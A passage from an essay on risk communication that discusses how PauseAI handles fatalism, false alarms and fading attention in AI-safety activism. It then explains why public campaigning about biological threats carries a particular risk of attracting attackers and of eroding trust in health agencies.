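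PauseAI tries to counter fatalism by giving people something to do with others. da Rui and Fournes cite research by the sociologist Doug McAdam on volunteers who applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising, not in the strength of their convictions. If that holds for AI, recruiting activists' friends would do more than making the whole public more afraid. PauseAI's protests were still small when the essay was written, and the largest AI safety protest it had organised drew about 300 people.

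Campaigners could lose credibility if they predict a disaster that doesn't come. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher rate of false alarms, presumably because residents had stopped taking warnings seriously. Campaigners can reduce this risk by not naming a year, but a date is one of the easiest ways to make a threat feel urgent, and PauseAI lists a lack of urgency among the main reasons there is no pause. Campaigners could also lose credibility if safeguards worked, because a prevented catastrophe would look much like a false alarm.

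Attention may fade before governments act, as it did after COVID-19. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* predicts that AI will be different, because a pandemic recedes while AI will keep spreading through the economy. That could keep people worried about jobs, but people can also get used to a technology they use every day. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement has to exist before a crisis so that it can use the brief surge of interest. Birkland's research on disasters supports this, but keeping a movement ready is expensive. When da Rui and Fournes wrote, PauseAI had only enough money to last until October 2026.

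### Why biology is different

A campaign about biological weapons could interest attackers in using them. In 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior associate of Osama bin Laden, wrote that his group had noticed biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer he bought in Kabul and reported it in *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004). Officials who wanted better defences had apparently helped to interest a terrorist group in the weapons, even though they hadn't published instructions for making them.

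That makes it risky to tell the public that AI has made pathogens easy to design, even though the claim might raise concern effectively. It is also risky to publicise which DNA suppliers don't screen their orders. AI campaigners face less of this problem when they warn about loss of control, because describing a runaway system doesn't help anyone much to build one.

Publicity about laboratories can also damage trust in the people who would respond to an outbreak. Warning voters that a laboratory accident might cause the next pandemic can make them less willing to trust scientists to stop it with vaccines and disease surveillance. Suspicion of laboratories and distrust of health agencies have both shaped biosecurity policy since COVID-19. The pandemic and the government's response to it caused much of this distrust, and the contribution of publicity about laboratories is unclear.

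Silence also does harm, most clearly when legislators divide up the budget. Rachel Kahn Best followed federal research funding for 53 diseases in *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012) and found that diseases with stronger advocacy gained more money. Patients and their families do much of this advocacy, but nobody yet has the disease that will cause the next pandemic, so no patients can advocate for preparedness. Families bereaved by COVID-19 might be the nearest substitute, since people who knew someone who died were more likely to support federal preparedness funding.

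Advocates can campaign for most preparedness measures without describing an attack. Vaccine factories, stockpiles, clean indoor air and disease surveillance also help against natural outbreaks, so advocates can cite the last pandemic rather than the worst one imaginable. Specific weaknesses, such as ways to evade DNA screening, are better reported privately to the people who can fix them. Outsiders then can't tell whether anyone has fixed them, which makes independent auditors with access to confidential information more important in biosecurity than in most areas of policy.
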